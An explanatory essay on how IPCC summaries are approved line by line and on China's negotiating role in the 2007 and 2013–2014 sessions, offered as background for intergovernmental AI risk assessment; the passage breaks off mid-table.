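# China in the approval of IPCC reports, and what it suggests for joint AI risk assessment

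## How governments approve an IPCC summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses what scientists know about climate change. Government delegates negotiate the wording of its summaries sentence by sentence, and China has been one of the active negotiators since 2007. Since 2023 scientists have also written assessments of the risks of artificial intelligence, but governments have not negotiated the wording of these. Some people want governments to approve the AI assessments in the same way, while others fear this. The IPCC's sessions are the obvious source of evidence on what would happen.

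Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. It now has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature, and they completed six full assessments between 1990 and 2023, according to *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025), a meeting report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III the ways of cutting emissions. States care about the wording of the results because they cite them when negotiating commitments under the UN climate treaty, the UNFCCC.

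According to *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024), each Working Group produces an underlying report of more than 1,000 pages and a Summary for Policymakers of about 30. The IPCC's procedures for preparing reports (IPCC 2013) reserve the word "approval" for the summary and define it as "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". Governments only "accept" the underlying report, which means they agree that as a whole it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. The chapters remain the responsibility of the lead authors, the scientists who wrote them, and the cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail". After acceptance, the lead authors may still change a chapter where it would otherwise contradict the summary, so wording that governments negotiated can end up in the chapters.

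### One sentence in Bangkok

In spring 2007, Working Group III met in Bangkok to approve its summary for the Fourth Assessment Report. A sentence about nuclear power went through nearly every step the approval procedure allows.

The two co-chairs of a Working Group, experts elected by the member governments, are responsible for the draft summary and usually recruit two authors from each chapter to help write it. Experts and governments comment on an early version, and governments then send written comments on the final draft. For the Bangkok session they sent about 1,500, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *9th Session of IPCC Working Group III* (2007). From these comments, the authors learn which passages governments will dispute. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observation of plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes authors and co-chairs checking that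 they can defend each statement in the draft, and adds that this may lead to self-censorship. Governments therefore exert some of their influence before the session, and little of it is visible in the session itself.

The co-chair projects the text on a screen in the plenary hall. The section's authors explain the evidence from the podium, and delegates ask for the floor to propose changes. For example, the United States wanted to strike the mention of weapons proliferation from the text on nuclear power, and Germany objected.

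When the plenary cannot settle a sentence, the chair sends the dispute to a smaller meeting. A contact group is formal, with a room, a schedule and two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A huddle is informal and often takes place at the back of the hall or in a corridor. Authors work with the delegates in both. The sentence on nuclear energy went to informal consultations, which produced wording that nuclear energy can make "an increased contribution" to cutting emissions. Spain rejected "increased". Bert Metz, one of the co-chairs, suggested giving percentages, but Spain and Germany advised against it. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, appealed for "a moderately increased contribution". Spain and Italy responded by proposing "could make". The US delegation complained that the sentence was getting weaker and asked why delegates accepted modelling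 results for renewable energy but not for nuclear.

The meeting was due to end on Thursday, but after more consultations a new text reached the plenary early on Friday morning. It followed the form of the sentence on renewables and used percentages instead of adjectives, as Metz had suggested. It stated that nuclear power supplied 16 percent of electricity in 2005 and can have an 18 percent share in 2030 at carbon prices of up to 50 dollars a tonne, with safety, weapons proliferation and waste as constraints. Austria still objected because the sentence left out the decline of nuclear power between 2002 and 2006. The Working Group approved the text anyway and added a footnote that read, "Austria could not agree with this statement" (Skea 2025, *Aspiring to consensus*).

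A sentence is usually approved when the chair looks round the hall and no delegate asks for the floor, since silence counts as consent. Other sentences are deleted. In Bangkok, the draft had a bullet point with examples of the limits of geo-engineering, such as that blocking sunlight does little about ocean acidification. Belgium and New Zealand wanted to delete it because they feared it would weaken the message, while the United States wanted to keep it. The Working Group cut the bullet point but kept a heading that describes geo-engineering as largely speculative and unproven. Delegates who ask for a deletion are therefore not always trying to soften a summary.

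After the Working Group approves its summary, the full Panel must also accept it. The Panel may note disagreements but cannot change the text, because every government was free to attend the Working Group.

### The footnote rule

Austria's footnote is based on a general rule. Principle 10 of *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC 2013) requires delegates to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail, they explain their differing views and can ask for a record of them. Disagreements about science, technology or economics go into the document itself, while those about policy or procedure go into the report of the session, which far fewer people read. In 2018 the United States used the session report to record that approving the summary on 1.5°C of warming did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

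Formally, one country cannot block a sentence, because the others can record its objection in a footnote and move on. The rule has force because delegates dislike seeing their country named in a summary. De Pryck finds that they generally ask to have their reservations put in the minutes instead.

The best-known case dates from 1995, when Working Group I met in Madrid to approve its summary for the Second Assessment Report. Hughes retells it from Chemnick's 2018 account. The Saudi delegation, under Mohammad Al-Sabban, repeatedly objected to the text. It skipped the huddle where other delegates and the authors worked out acceptable language, then objected when that language came back to the plenary. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper and pointed out that the Saudis could have sent somebody. Al-Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have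 an independent opinion". But by then no other country supported Saudi Arabia, and it withdrew the objection when faced with being the only country named in a footnote.

The same threat did not sway Austria twelve years later, presumably because Austria did not mind being known as an opponent of nuclear power. It also did not sway Tuvalu, which got its own footnote in Bangkok. The draft described forestry as a way to cut emissions at low cost, and Tuvalu asked to qualify the low costs as "initial." Metz answered that the underlying chapter did not support the word. In its footnote, Tuvalu disputed the summary by quoting the underlying report's finding that costs rise significantly once one counts what the land could have earned from other uses.

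In each of these cases, a single country objected. The rule probably works much less well against a group. The other governments lose little when a footnote names one country, but a footnote naming several of the largest emitters would show that there was no consensus to report. Governments would then be more willing to accept vaguer wording or drop the sentence altogether.

### Where the rule came from

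Line-by-line approval developed piecemeal. Early in 1989 the IPCC's Bureau, its elected leadership, accepted a proposal from Working Group I for a short policy document to go with the full report. Hughes describes the meeting that approved the first one, for the 1990 assessment, as modest. Delegates from 35 countries attended the three-day meeting, along with environmental groups and representatives of the oil and coal industries. Participants remembered it as collegial and its standards as scientific.

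Governments clashed over a synthesis of all three Working Groups' work presented by Bert Bolin, the first chair of the IPCC. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty. The Soviet delegation wanted caveats and a mention of possible benefits to agriculture. Brazil presented a new study that disputed the report's account of the effects of tropical deforestation. The session ended at four in the morning, a day late, with most of the delegates on the podium shouting at each other. Delegates replaced Bolin's text with long extracts from Working Group I's summary and the less contentious conclusions of the other two groups.

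Governments were bargaining over the wording of summaries before any rule told them to go line by line. In 1991 the IPCC adopted the language about best endeavours and recorded differences, and in 1993 it formalised the existing practice by requiring summaries to undergo "final line-by-line approval" in a plenary of the Working Group. Between those dates states had agreed the UNFCCC, which meant that any phrase in a summary could be used in treaty talks.

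Defenders of the procedure value it because it commits governments to the report. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the Fourth Assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents", and De Pryck notes that governments are generally expected not to dispute in the UNFCCC what they have approved in the IPCC. But in December 2018, two months after the IPCC had approved the summary of the 1.5°C report by consensus, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report at the climate conference.

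### What delegates, co-chairs and authors can do

A delegate can object to a sentence, propose a different one, or ask the authors to add a finding from the underlying report. The argument must rest on that report or on the IPCC's own rules. A government's dislike of a sentence is not an admissible reason, even if everyone in the room knows it is the real one. Well-prepared delegates therefore have an advantage. So do larger delegations, because one person cannot attend the plenary and a contact group at the same time. Hughes finds that 104 of the 177 countries that attended at least one of five approvals of the overall Synthesis Report sent a single delegate. She puts the core of active countries at roughly 30.

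Delegates can also use delay to their advantage, because dropping a disputed sentence becomes more attractive as the session runs late. They can keep intervening, reopen text that the plenary has already approved, or skip a contact group and then reject its result, as the Saudis did in Madrid. A one-person delegation, however, may miss a contact group without meaning to cause delay.

Co-chairs also control timing. They decide the order of the sections, who presides over each, and when governments first see the final draft. Releasing it early gives delegations time to harden their positions, but the session opens with complaints if it comes late. Experienced chairs told Hughes that they go slowly at first to earn delegates' trust, which they rely on later when time runs short.

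Only the lead authors can rule on whether a proposed wording is consistent with the underlying report. According to De Pryck, governments generally cannot change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are ready to expose the IPCC to severe criticism, although everyone presses the authors to compromise. Authors can also threaten to resign, as they did when delegates were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report of the Fifth Assessment. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalls that the delegates then suddenly became more cooperative.

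Still, the ruling applies to words on the screen. If governments agree to delete a sentence, the authors have no wording left to test against the evidence. The procedure therefore protects a summary against false statements much better than against omissions. Researchers who compared drafts with final texts found that summaries tend to grow during approval, but we can learn little from that about what was removed.

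### Words for certainty

Many disputes concern a single adverb, because IPCC reports define the adverbs they use. A likelihood term states how probable an outcome is. The definitions below come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), and the terms meant practically the same in the 2007 reports.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
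|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" for 95 percent and above, and "more likely than not" for anything over 50.

The upper ranges of the likelihood scale overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. If a delegate asks the authors to drop "very", the resulting sentence is less informative, but the authors cannot call it false. This makes the scale hard for them to defend, because their power is to rule on consistency.

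Confidence levels are a separate scale for how well supported a finding is, and the scale's meaning has changed. For the 2007 reports, the IPCC (2005) defined each level as a chance of being correct. "Very high confidence" meant at least 9 in 10, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10 and "very low" less than 1 in 10. Unlike the likelihood terms, these levels do not nest, so moving from "very high" to "high", a change disputed in Brussels in 2007, meant making a different claim about the odds.

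The Working Groups did not all express uncertainty in the same way that year. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), which covers the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports, Working Group I relied mostly on likelihood and Working Group II on a mixture of likelihood and confidence. Working Group III used neither and instead graded the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement in the literature.

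In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an outside reviewer of the IPCC, recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to put subjective probabilities on ill-defined outcomes. The guidance issued that year kept the scale's five words but removed their numbers. Authors now judge the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high), derive a confidence level from the two, and explain the judgment in the chapter. Mastrandrea and colleagues state that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". They also accept that different authors could assign different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement. This is probably more honest than giving a figure of 8 in 10 for a claim nobody can quantify. When a delegate asks for "medium" in place of "high", the authors can point to their written reasoning but not to a number. The framework had not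 changed when *Confident, likely, or both* examined the three special reports that followed the Fifth Assessment, and critics had by then complained that authors applied it inconsistently.

### Attribution and responsibility

Both scales apply to questions that evidence can answer. The central one is whether human emissions caused the observed warming. Skea compares the IPCC's successive answers. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". By the Sixth Assessment, it stated that it is "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". Governments contested the wording, but it became firmer as the evidence accumulated.

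Responsibility concerns which countries caused the problem and should bear its costs, and evidence does not settle it in the same way. Before governments approved the Working Group III summary of 2014, one of them objected to a statement in the underlying report that developed countries bear much of the causal responsibility because of their historical emissions. In a comment that Hughes reprints, it called the statement biased and factually incorrect, arguing that developing countries had produced 48 percent of cumulative emissions between 1850 and 2010. Another comment was a request to weigh anticipated future emissions alongside past ones. Developing countries, by contrast, wanted to emphasize historical emissions.

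Even if everybody accepts the 48 percent, a different starting year or dividing by population would give a different figure, and each version would be a correct calculation. An author can rule that a number is wrong but has no scientific basis for ruling that 1850 is the fair starting year. The choice also has financial consequences, because the UNFCCC assigns countries "common but differentiated responsibilities" and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts for developed countries only. Disputes over responsibility will therefore probably last longer than disputes over attribution and end more often in deletion.

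### What the record leaves out

Most of what outsiders know about these sessions comes from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Its writers sit in the plenary and note which country asked for what, sometimes in fine detail. For instance, their report on the IPCC's 2025 meeting in Hangzhou notes that Saudi Arabia asked to replace "general support" with "support was expressed" in the minutes of an earlier meeting.

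Hughes points out that the Bulletin does not attribute statements to countries in contact groups or huddles. There are exceptions, such as the report on Bangkok, which names Brazil and Peru as the countries behind a footnote on land-use measurements that came out of a contact group. Usually, though, a reader can see what a delegation demanded in open session and what the final text says, but has to guess at the bargaining in between. Because the hardest sentences go to contact groups, the record is least complete for the negotiations that matter most.

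Other sources help a little. The IPCC publishes governments' written comments, but in the 2014 collection it removed the country's name from most of them. Some authors have published their own accounts. Robert Stavins wrote after the 2014 session that government representatives in the closed groups "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". His account is first-hand, but he had just lost much of his section, so it may not be impartial.

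Counting interventions does not solve the problem either, because a delegation that stays silent while another makes its case does not appear in the Bulletin. Hughes observes that other countries with deep interests in fossil fuels can leave the objecting, and the resentment it causes, to Saudi Arabia.

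## 2007: China and the wording of certainty in Paris, Brussels and Bangkok

Accounts of the sessions that approved the IPCC's 1990 and 1995 reports barely mention China. Governments approved the Fourth Assessment's three Working Group summaries in 2007. Hughes finds that by this assessment China was sending one of the largest delegations, about 15 people on average, and had begun to play a central part in the negotiations. It was also among the ten countries that commented most on the first draft of Working Group I's summary.

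In 2007 the Chinese scientist Qin Dahe co-chaired Working Group I with the American atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon. Qin also led the Chinese delegation and headed the China Meteorological Administration, which coordinates China's work with the IPCC. According to the Beijing Climate Center, the delegation included experts from the ministries for foreign affairs, science, agriculture and water, and from the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. Before the session, the administration had specialists assess the draft, held seminars for experts and officials from different ministries to discuss the key issues, and selected the comments to submit as the government's view. China could also draw on the 29 Chinese experts who worked on the Fourth Assessment, ten of them in Working Group I.

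Qin's position was odd. *Draft Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2006) lists him among the 31 scientists who drafted the text for Paris, and the delegation he led then asked to weaken some of its main findings. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *10th Session of the IPCC Working Group I (WGI)* (2007), Solomon rather than Qin handled those disputes. Tact was not necessarily the reason, since by convention the co-chair from a developed country does most of the chairing.

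### "Very likely" in Paris

Working Group I met in Paris from 29 January to 1 February 2007. The most important finding in its draft summary was that increases in greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century, which meant a probability above 90 percent. Six years of research had strengthened the wording from "likely", or above 66 percent, in the 2001 assessment.

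On Thursday morning, China and Saudi Arabia proposed "likely" or "increasingly very likely". "Likely" would have returned the finding to its 2001 level of certainty. "Increasingly" is not defined on the IPCC's scale, and readers could have taken it to mean that the evidence was still incomplete.

Fourteen countries opposed them: New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Argentina, the United States, France, Canada, Australia, Germany, Austria, Japan, Kenya and Sweden. The lead authors opposed them too. The US delegation, whose government had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, urged delegates not to redo the underlying assessment. Belgium remarked that the summary was "for" policymakers and not "by" them. The split was not between rich and poor countries, since Argentina and Kenya were among the opponents.

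Solomon and Australia then pointed to the footnote rule, which had isolated Saudi Arabia in Madrid in 1995. Colombia instead suggested a footnote repeating the definition of "very likely", and China asked for a reference to the uncertainty of climate models. The delegates settled on a footnote that names no country and reads, "consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies".

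The same is true of almost any scientific finding. The probability stayed above 90 percent, and China dropped its objection in return for a footnote that did not weaken the finding. The footnote may still have been useful to the delegation, which could report at home that the text now mentioned uncertainty.

### The comparison with the Sun

China and Saudi Arabia had more success with a sentence about the Sun, which would be an obvious alternative explanation for global warming. Alley and colleagues had compared the Sun's effect with that of human activity using radiative forcing, which measures how much a factor changes the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, in watts per square metre (W/m²). They put the forcing from human activities since 1750 at 1.6 W/m² and the forcing from changes in the Sun's output at 0.12 W/m², and wrote that the human contribution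 was "likely" at least five times greater.

The best estimates, 1.6 W/m² for human activities and 0.12 for the Sun, give a ratio of about 13, and Japan asked why the text put the factor at five and not ten. The authors answered that they had chosen five because of the error bars. The draft gives a range of 0.6 to 2.4 for human activities and 0.06 to 0.30 for the Sun. With the Sun at the top of its range and the human figure at its best estimate, the ratio is 1.6/0.30, or about 5.3. With the human figure at the bottom of its range and the Sun at its best estimate, it is 0.6/0.12, or 5. "Likely at least five times" was therefore already cautious, since within these ranges the ratio drops below five only if the human figure is lower than its best estimate and the Sun's is higher. In the most extreme case, the ratio would be 2.

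China and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the comparison, arguing that the levels of confidence behind the two figures could not be compared. The UK, France, Germany, New Zealand and others wanted to keep it. The United States and others replied that data on solar forcing had been extremely good since satellites began to measure it. But satellites had been measuring the Sun for only about three decades, and the comparison went back to 1750. The underlying chapter rated scientific understanding of the solar figure as low. China therefore had a point about the evidence, although the wide solar range and the word "likely" arguably already accounted for it.

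A contact group led by Egypt and France failed to agree and handed the question back to Solomon. Late Thursday night she proposed removing the comparison, and the delegates accepted.

The underlying chapter (IPCC, 2007) still states that human forcing is likely to be at least five times greater than solar forcing. It adds that natural forcing is "exceptionally unlikely" to have had a warming influence comparable to that of human forcing from 1950 to 2005. The approved summary also kept the solar estimate of 0.12, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. But most readers of a summary do not check the chapters, and few policymakers will do the calculation.

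Both disputes in Paris began with the same two countries objecting and a larger group defending the authors. They probably ended differently because the summary could do without the solar comparison. Solomon could not settle the other dispute by deleting the sentence, because a summary of climate science that did not state whether humans were causing the warming would have been absurd.

### When the authors agreed with China

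Other governments in Paris wanted the text to sound more alarming, and the authors sometimes sided with China against them. Germany and Canada suggested a new sentence to highlight the stronger warming trend of the previous 25 years. China objected that the climate also varies naturally from decade to decade, and the authors supported it. Canada, Germany and Switzerland then proposed a reference to accelerating warming. China, New Zealand and South Africa opposed it for the same reason, again with the authors' support, and the reference stayed out. This was consistent with what the authors had written in their own draft, that they could not tell whether a faster rise in sea level since 1993 reflected a lasting trend or decadal variability.

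Germany also asked for an abrupt shutdown of the Atlantic circulation that carries heat northwards to be described as "unlikely" this century, rather than "very unlikely" as in the draft, because many studies had left out meltwater from Greenland. The authors refused, since they put the chance well below 1 in 10, the upper limit for "very unlikely". Belgium wanted a probability that the climate is much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the best estimate. Solomon replied that the authors had tried to calculate one and could not.

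Several of China's smaller requests also made the text more accurate, or at least did it no harm. The delegation pointed out that scientists did not yet understand the indirect effects of aerosols, the fine particles that can cool the climate by altering clouds. After that, the text claimed better understanding of only "some aspects" of aerosols. China also got the text to mention the large year-to-year swings in carbon dioxide growth. It was less persuasive when it asked to delete sentences on how much the carbon cycle's response to warming would reduce permissible emissions, arguing that they relied on only three models. The authors answered that a fuller study with eleven models showed a similar spread, and the sentences stayed in with less emphatic wording.

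By late Thursday night, only one sentence in the summary remained to be agreed. It compared future temperatures in Greenland with those of about 125,000 years ago, when the sea stood 4 to 6 metres higher. China, the Bahamas and Saudi Arabia called it repetitive, because an earlier section already described that period. China added that policymakers might conclude that such a rise could happen within the next hundred years. This was a reasonable worry, since ice sheets take much longer than that to melt. China said it was willing to finish and accepted the sentence.

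The late hour weakened China's position, although it usually helps the country that objects. More than 350 journalists were in Paris for the release the next day, and by continuing to object, China would have held up the entire report over a single comparison.

### "Very high confidence" in Brussels

Two months later in Brussels, Working Group II negotiated its summary on the impacts of climate change. The worst dispute concerned the main finding on impacts that scientists had already observed. *Taking the Heat out of Global Warming* (2007), the campaign site DesMogBlog's comparison of the text before and after the session, gives the original finding that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems "on all continents and in some oceans". The authors had assigned this "very high confidence", which then meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct.

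According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007), China, supported by Saudi Arabia, proposed "high confidence", or about 8 in 10. France, Austria, Belgium, the UK, the United States, Germany, Canada and others opposed changing the lead authors' assessment. The UK offered to use the other scale and call the impacts "very likely". China opposed that too, unsurprisingly, since "very likely" also begins at 90 percent.

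A contact group led by Belgium and Sudan discussed the sentence. The authors stood by their confidence level. They explained that several independent lines of evidence supported the same conclusion, and that because each justified high confidence on its own, together they justified more.

The plenary returned to the question early on Friday morning, hours after the meeting should have ended. The authors went through the scientific basis again. The Chinese delegate replied that scientists in his delegation disagreed, and Saudi Arabia continued to support him. The authors then said that if "very" had to be removed, they wanted a footnote stating that they disagreed with the sentence and had very high confidence in the finding. They called it unprecedented in the IPCC for a government to question sound and widely used methods in this way, and asked to record a formal protest.

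Fox News' *Scientists*, an Associated Press story based partly on watching the last three and a half hours of debate, reports that Cynthia Rosenzweig of NASA filed the protest and walked out of the building. She later returned and made peace. Other scientists talked about leaving the process.

Near the end of the meeting, the United States suggested deleting the confidence level and keeping the rest of the sentence. Japan asked for a footnote saying that the authors had very high confidence in the sentence, and the authors strongly supported this request. The final text contains neither the confidence level nor the footnote.

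The American proposal got round the authors' power to rule on wording, because they could call "high" wrong but could not say the same of a sentence with no confidence level. In the approved version, observational evidence "from all continents and most oceans" shows the effects. Taken by itself, this sounds at least as firm as the draft, and "some oceans" had even become "most oceans", but it no longer included the authors' judgment of how sure they were.

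China's stated reason should not have carried much weight under the IPCC's rules, since the opinion of a delegation's scientists is not in the underlying report. The Chinese scientists may have had good grounds. The summary acknowledged that the data lacked geographical balance, with a "marked scarcity" in developing countries, which is a problem for a claim about all continents. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not record China making that argument about this sentence.

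The obvious remedy was a footnote naming China and Saudi Arabia. Delegates knew about this option, and Sudan asked for a footnote on another section that same night, but the Bulletin does not record anyone proposing one for China and Saudi Arabia. Coleen Vogel, one of the authors, told the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, that a statement has to be adjusted "till you have 100% consensus". This is not the formal rule, but it is apparently how the rule felt to an author in the room. Yvo de Boer, then the UN's top climate official, defended the outcome by saying that some countries would not have accepted the science in the original wording, and that in exchange for the change "the countries are bound to this". A footnote recording China's dissent would have kept the confidence level but weakened the commitment that de Boer thought governments had secured by changing the wording.

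Poor timekeeping made things worse. Hughes reports that many participants thought the session was badly run and that some called it one of the worst they had attended. Delegates reached the last two of the summary's five sections only after ten o'clock on the final evening. The interpreters left at two in the morning, and a press conference was due at ten. Martin Parry, one of the co-chairs, admitted that some passages were cut because there was no time to work on them.

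The United States was also responsible for some of the cuts. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it asked to delete "millions more people" from the passage on floods. Fox News ran the story under a headline that blamed China and Saudi Arabia for watering down the report, even though the story's examples include a lower number of people at risk of flooding. The US delegation also got an entire section removed that listed the systems and regions most at risk, over the objections of Germany, France, South Africa and several others.

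### What independent evidence adds

A numerical example makes the reasoning about independent lines of evidence easier to judge. Suppose two independent lines each have an 8 in 10 chance of being right. The chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance that at least one is right is 0.96. This is above the 0.9 needed for very high confidence.

A slightly different calculation may be closer to the intended meaning. If the finding starts with even odds of being true, a line of evidence that would raise its probability to 0.8 multiplies the odds by four. A second, equally strong and independent line multiplies them by four again, to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. The claim that two findings of high confidence can support one of very high confidence was therefore right.

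This depends on the two lines being independent. If both rely on the same temperature records, for example, then whenever one is wrong, the other might be wrong half the time. The chance that both fail would then be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance that at least one holds would be 0.9, the bottom of the "very high" range. If the two always fail together, the chance that at least one holds stays at 0.8.

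The lines of evidence also have to bear on the same claim. If one shows that warming is affecting glaciers and the other that it is affecting birds, a sentence asserting both is true only if both findings are right. If the findings are independent and each has a 0.8 probability of being right, the probability that both are is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The Brussels sentence fell between these two cases. "Many natural systems" could still be true if a few examples were wrong, but "on all continents" would be unsupported if the evidence for one continent failed.

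The authors had far more than two lines of evidence. For a related finding, they had selected 29,000 series of observations from about 80,000, drawn from 577 studies of physical and biological systems. Having so many series protects the finding against separate mistakes, but not against a mistake that all the studies share. Still, it is hard to imagine one error that would affect glaciers, lakes, plants and animals in the same direction. The authors probably had the stronger argument, though the weak coverage of some continents was a fair reason to question it.

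The Working Group did not apply their reasoning consistently. In a passage on marine and freshwater life, the draft gave the overall statement "very high confidence", but two of its three examples had only "high confidence". China asked how the statement could be more certain than most of its examples. By the authors' reasoning it could be, if the examples were independent evidence for one claim. But Australia warned against giving the impression that the IPCC overstated its confidence, and the delegates agreed on "high".

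China also questioned the statement that "more than 90%" of the 29,000 series were consistent with warming. After the authors explained further, the figure became "more than 89%". The true share was presumably just below 90 percent, in which case the correction was right and shows how closely the Chinese delegation had read the text.

In a dispute over a table of future impacts, the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and India wanted to include only findings with high confidence. South Africa objected that findings with medium confidence matter when the subject is risk. One of the authors agreed, because risk is probability multiplied by impact. A table limited to the most certain findings would leave out a possible disaster because scientists know less about it, and a policymaker could wrongly conclude that there was no danger.

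Some of China's requests in Brussels concerned the findings' implications for policy more than their certainty. China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia called for removing a paragraph about the growing information on how much emissions would have to fall to avoid particular impacts. China cited uncertainties and a lack of added value. Germany complained that references to cutting emissions were disappearing throughout the text, but the paragraph was deleted. China and Saudi Arabia also wanted to delete a paragraph stating that adaptation alone would not be enough. The Working Group kept that paragraph but removed its sentence on the need to cut emissions.

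### Evidence, agreement and cost in Bangkok

China's economic interests were more directly at stake in Bangkok, where Working Group III negotiated its summary on cutting emissions. An Associated Press report in the Sun Journal, based on governments' written comments, described both the United States and China as wanting to play down the conclusion that quick, affordable action could limit the worst effects of warming. The two countries did not always take the same side during the negotiations.

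Delegates first argued about the two words Working Group III used to grade its findings, "evidence" and "agreement". China, India, South Africa and others said that readers could take "evidence" to mean complete proof, particularly in other languages. The group added a dictionary definition in a footnote and an entry in the glossary. China, the United States and others wanted the text to make clear that "agreement" meant agreement in the published literature, not among the experts writing the report. Australia proposed defining it as "convergence in the literature". Most participants preferred this to Canada's "concurrence", but they chose "concurrence" because "convergence" was also part of the name of a well-known proposal for sharing out emissions cuts.

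These objections took up three meetings of a contact group and probably improved the text. "Evidence" means "proof" in translation, so findings with "much evidence" would have sounded more certain than the authors intended.

China next objected to the grade "much evidence" for one of the draft's estimates. According to that estimate, limiting greenhouse gases would, by 2030, change world GDP by somewhere between a 3 percent decrease and a small increase. China argued that the information on the strictest scenarios, which would hold concentrations at 445 to 535 parts per million, did not justify the grade. Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States, Belgium, Canada and Spain disagreed. The authors explained that the 3 percent figure came from 11 studies and was the highest estimate. After informal consultations, the grade became "medium evidence".

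The scale didn't specify how many studies count as "much evidence", so whether 11 were enough was a matter of judgment. China's case was reasonable. When Australia asked about a table of the same costs, the authors said that the literature on the strictest scenarios was sufficient for a range but not for a median. The estimate stayed in the summary, and governments could still quote it. But a government that wanted to argue that strict limits might cost more could now cite the IPCC's own grade.

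In Claims Journal's *IPCC Delegates Hammer Out Climate Change Report in Thailand* (2007), Michael Müller, Germany's deputy environment minister, said that China was trying to remove the lower end of the range of concentrations to protect its economic growth. He added that "a lot of countries are hiding behind the Chinese position". If China did ask for this, it failed, because the range in the approved summary still starts at 445 parts per million. The French delegate Michel Petit said that China and India had the most questions and requests for changes, but that delegates had so far always managed to overcome their concerns.

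China succeeded when it could point to the underlying report. The draft suggested that a carbon price of 20 to 50 dollars a tonne would encourage investment in cleaner products. China noted that studies in the chapters gave prices outside this range and proposed an upper limit above 100 dollars. The final text gives 20 to 80 dollars for 2030 and 30 to 155 dollars for 2050, along with lower prices from studies that allow for technological change. The correction made the summary reflect the chapters more accurately and made cutting emissions look more expensive.

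China had more difficulty adding material that the chapters lacked. The draft's account of emissions trends began in 1970, which left out the earlier emissions of Europe and North America but included most of China's rapid growth. China, supported by Brazil and Cuba, asked for data from before 1970 and cited a 2006 report on historical emissions by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The UK also favoured including earlier figures. The United States, Canada and the IPCC's chair, Pachauri, opposed adding information that was not in the underlying report. The Working Group instead accepted South Africa's wording on how far concentrations had risen since pre-industrial times, which reflected the accumulation of emissions without identifying who had produced them.

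Pachauri and the two governments were applying the rules correctly. In Brussels, however, China had also relied on its own scientists' opinion, which was outside the report, and the confidence level was removed. The difference is that in Brussels China wanted to take something out, and a government may be able to do that just by withholding consent until the others want to go home.

Historical emissions came up again on the last night. After midnight, Brazil, which had missed the contact group, asked to mention "past emissions" in the heading of the section on long-term cuts. Belgium, the UK, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States protested that delegates had already spent many hours on every word. China acknowledged this but, with Argentina and India, sympathized with Brazil. Informal consultations resumed at about 3:30 a.m., and Australia suggested a footnote as a compromise. According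 to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the delegates adopted China's wording for it, "historical GHG [greenhouse gas] emissions since pre-industrial times". The footnote gave no figures and named no countries, and both issues became major disputes in the next assessment.

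## 2013–2014: The carbon budget and the grouping of countries

The Bangkok footnote on historical emissions had left out figures and countries, but both came up again in the Fifth Assessment. In Stockholm in September 2013, Working Group I proposed a limit on the total carbon dioxide humanity can emit while keeping warming below 2°C. In Berlin in April 2014, Working Group III proposed charts showing which groups of countries had growing emissions. China objected to the limit and the charts, and only the limit was approved.

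Both sessions took place while governments were negotiating a new climate agreement that they planned to adopt in Paris in 2015. *UN climate report balances science and politics* (Ritter, 2014), an Associated Press story, reported that the United States and other industrialized countries wanted to end the Kyoto Protocol's division between developed and developing countries and have China, Brazil and India accept stricter cuts than poorer countries.

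### A fixed amount of carbon

Warming is nearly proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted since industrialization began. The usual explanation is that two effects roughly cancel out. Each additional tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but as emissions mount, the oceans absorb a smaller share of the carbon and of the heat. A limit on warming therefore implies a limit on total emissions, called the carbon budget, which equals the warming limit divided by the warming per tonne emitted.

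Scientists do not know k exactly, so the approved summary gives three budgets for 2°C. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of IPCC Working Group I* (2013) lists them in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon, or GtC. The last column below is 2°C divided by each budget.

| Chance of staying below 2°C | Total emissions since 1861–1880 | Warming per 1,000 GtC at which the budget just suffices |
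|---|---|---|
| More than 33% | up to about 1,560 GtC | 1.3°C |
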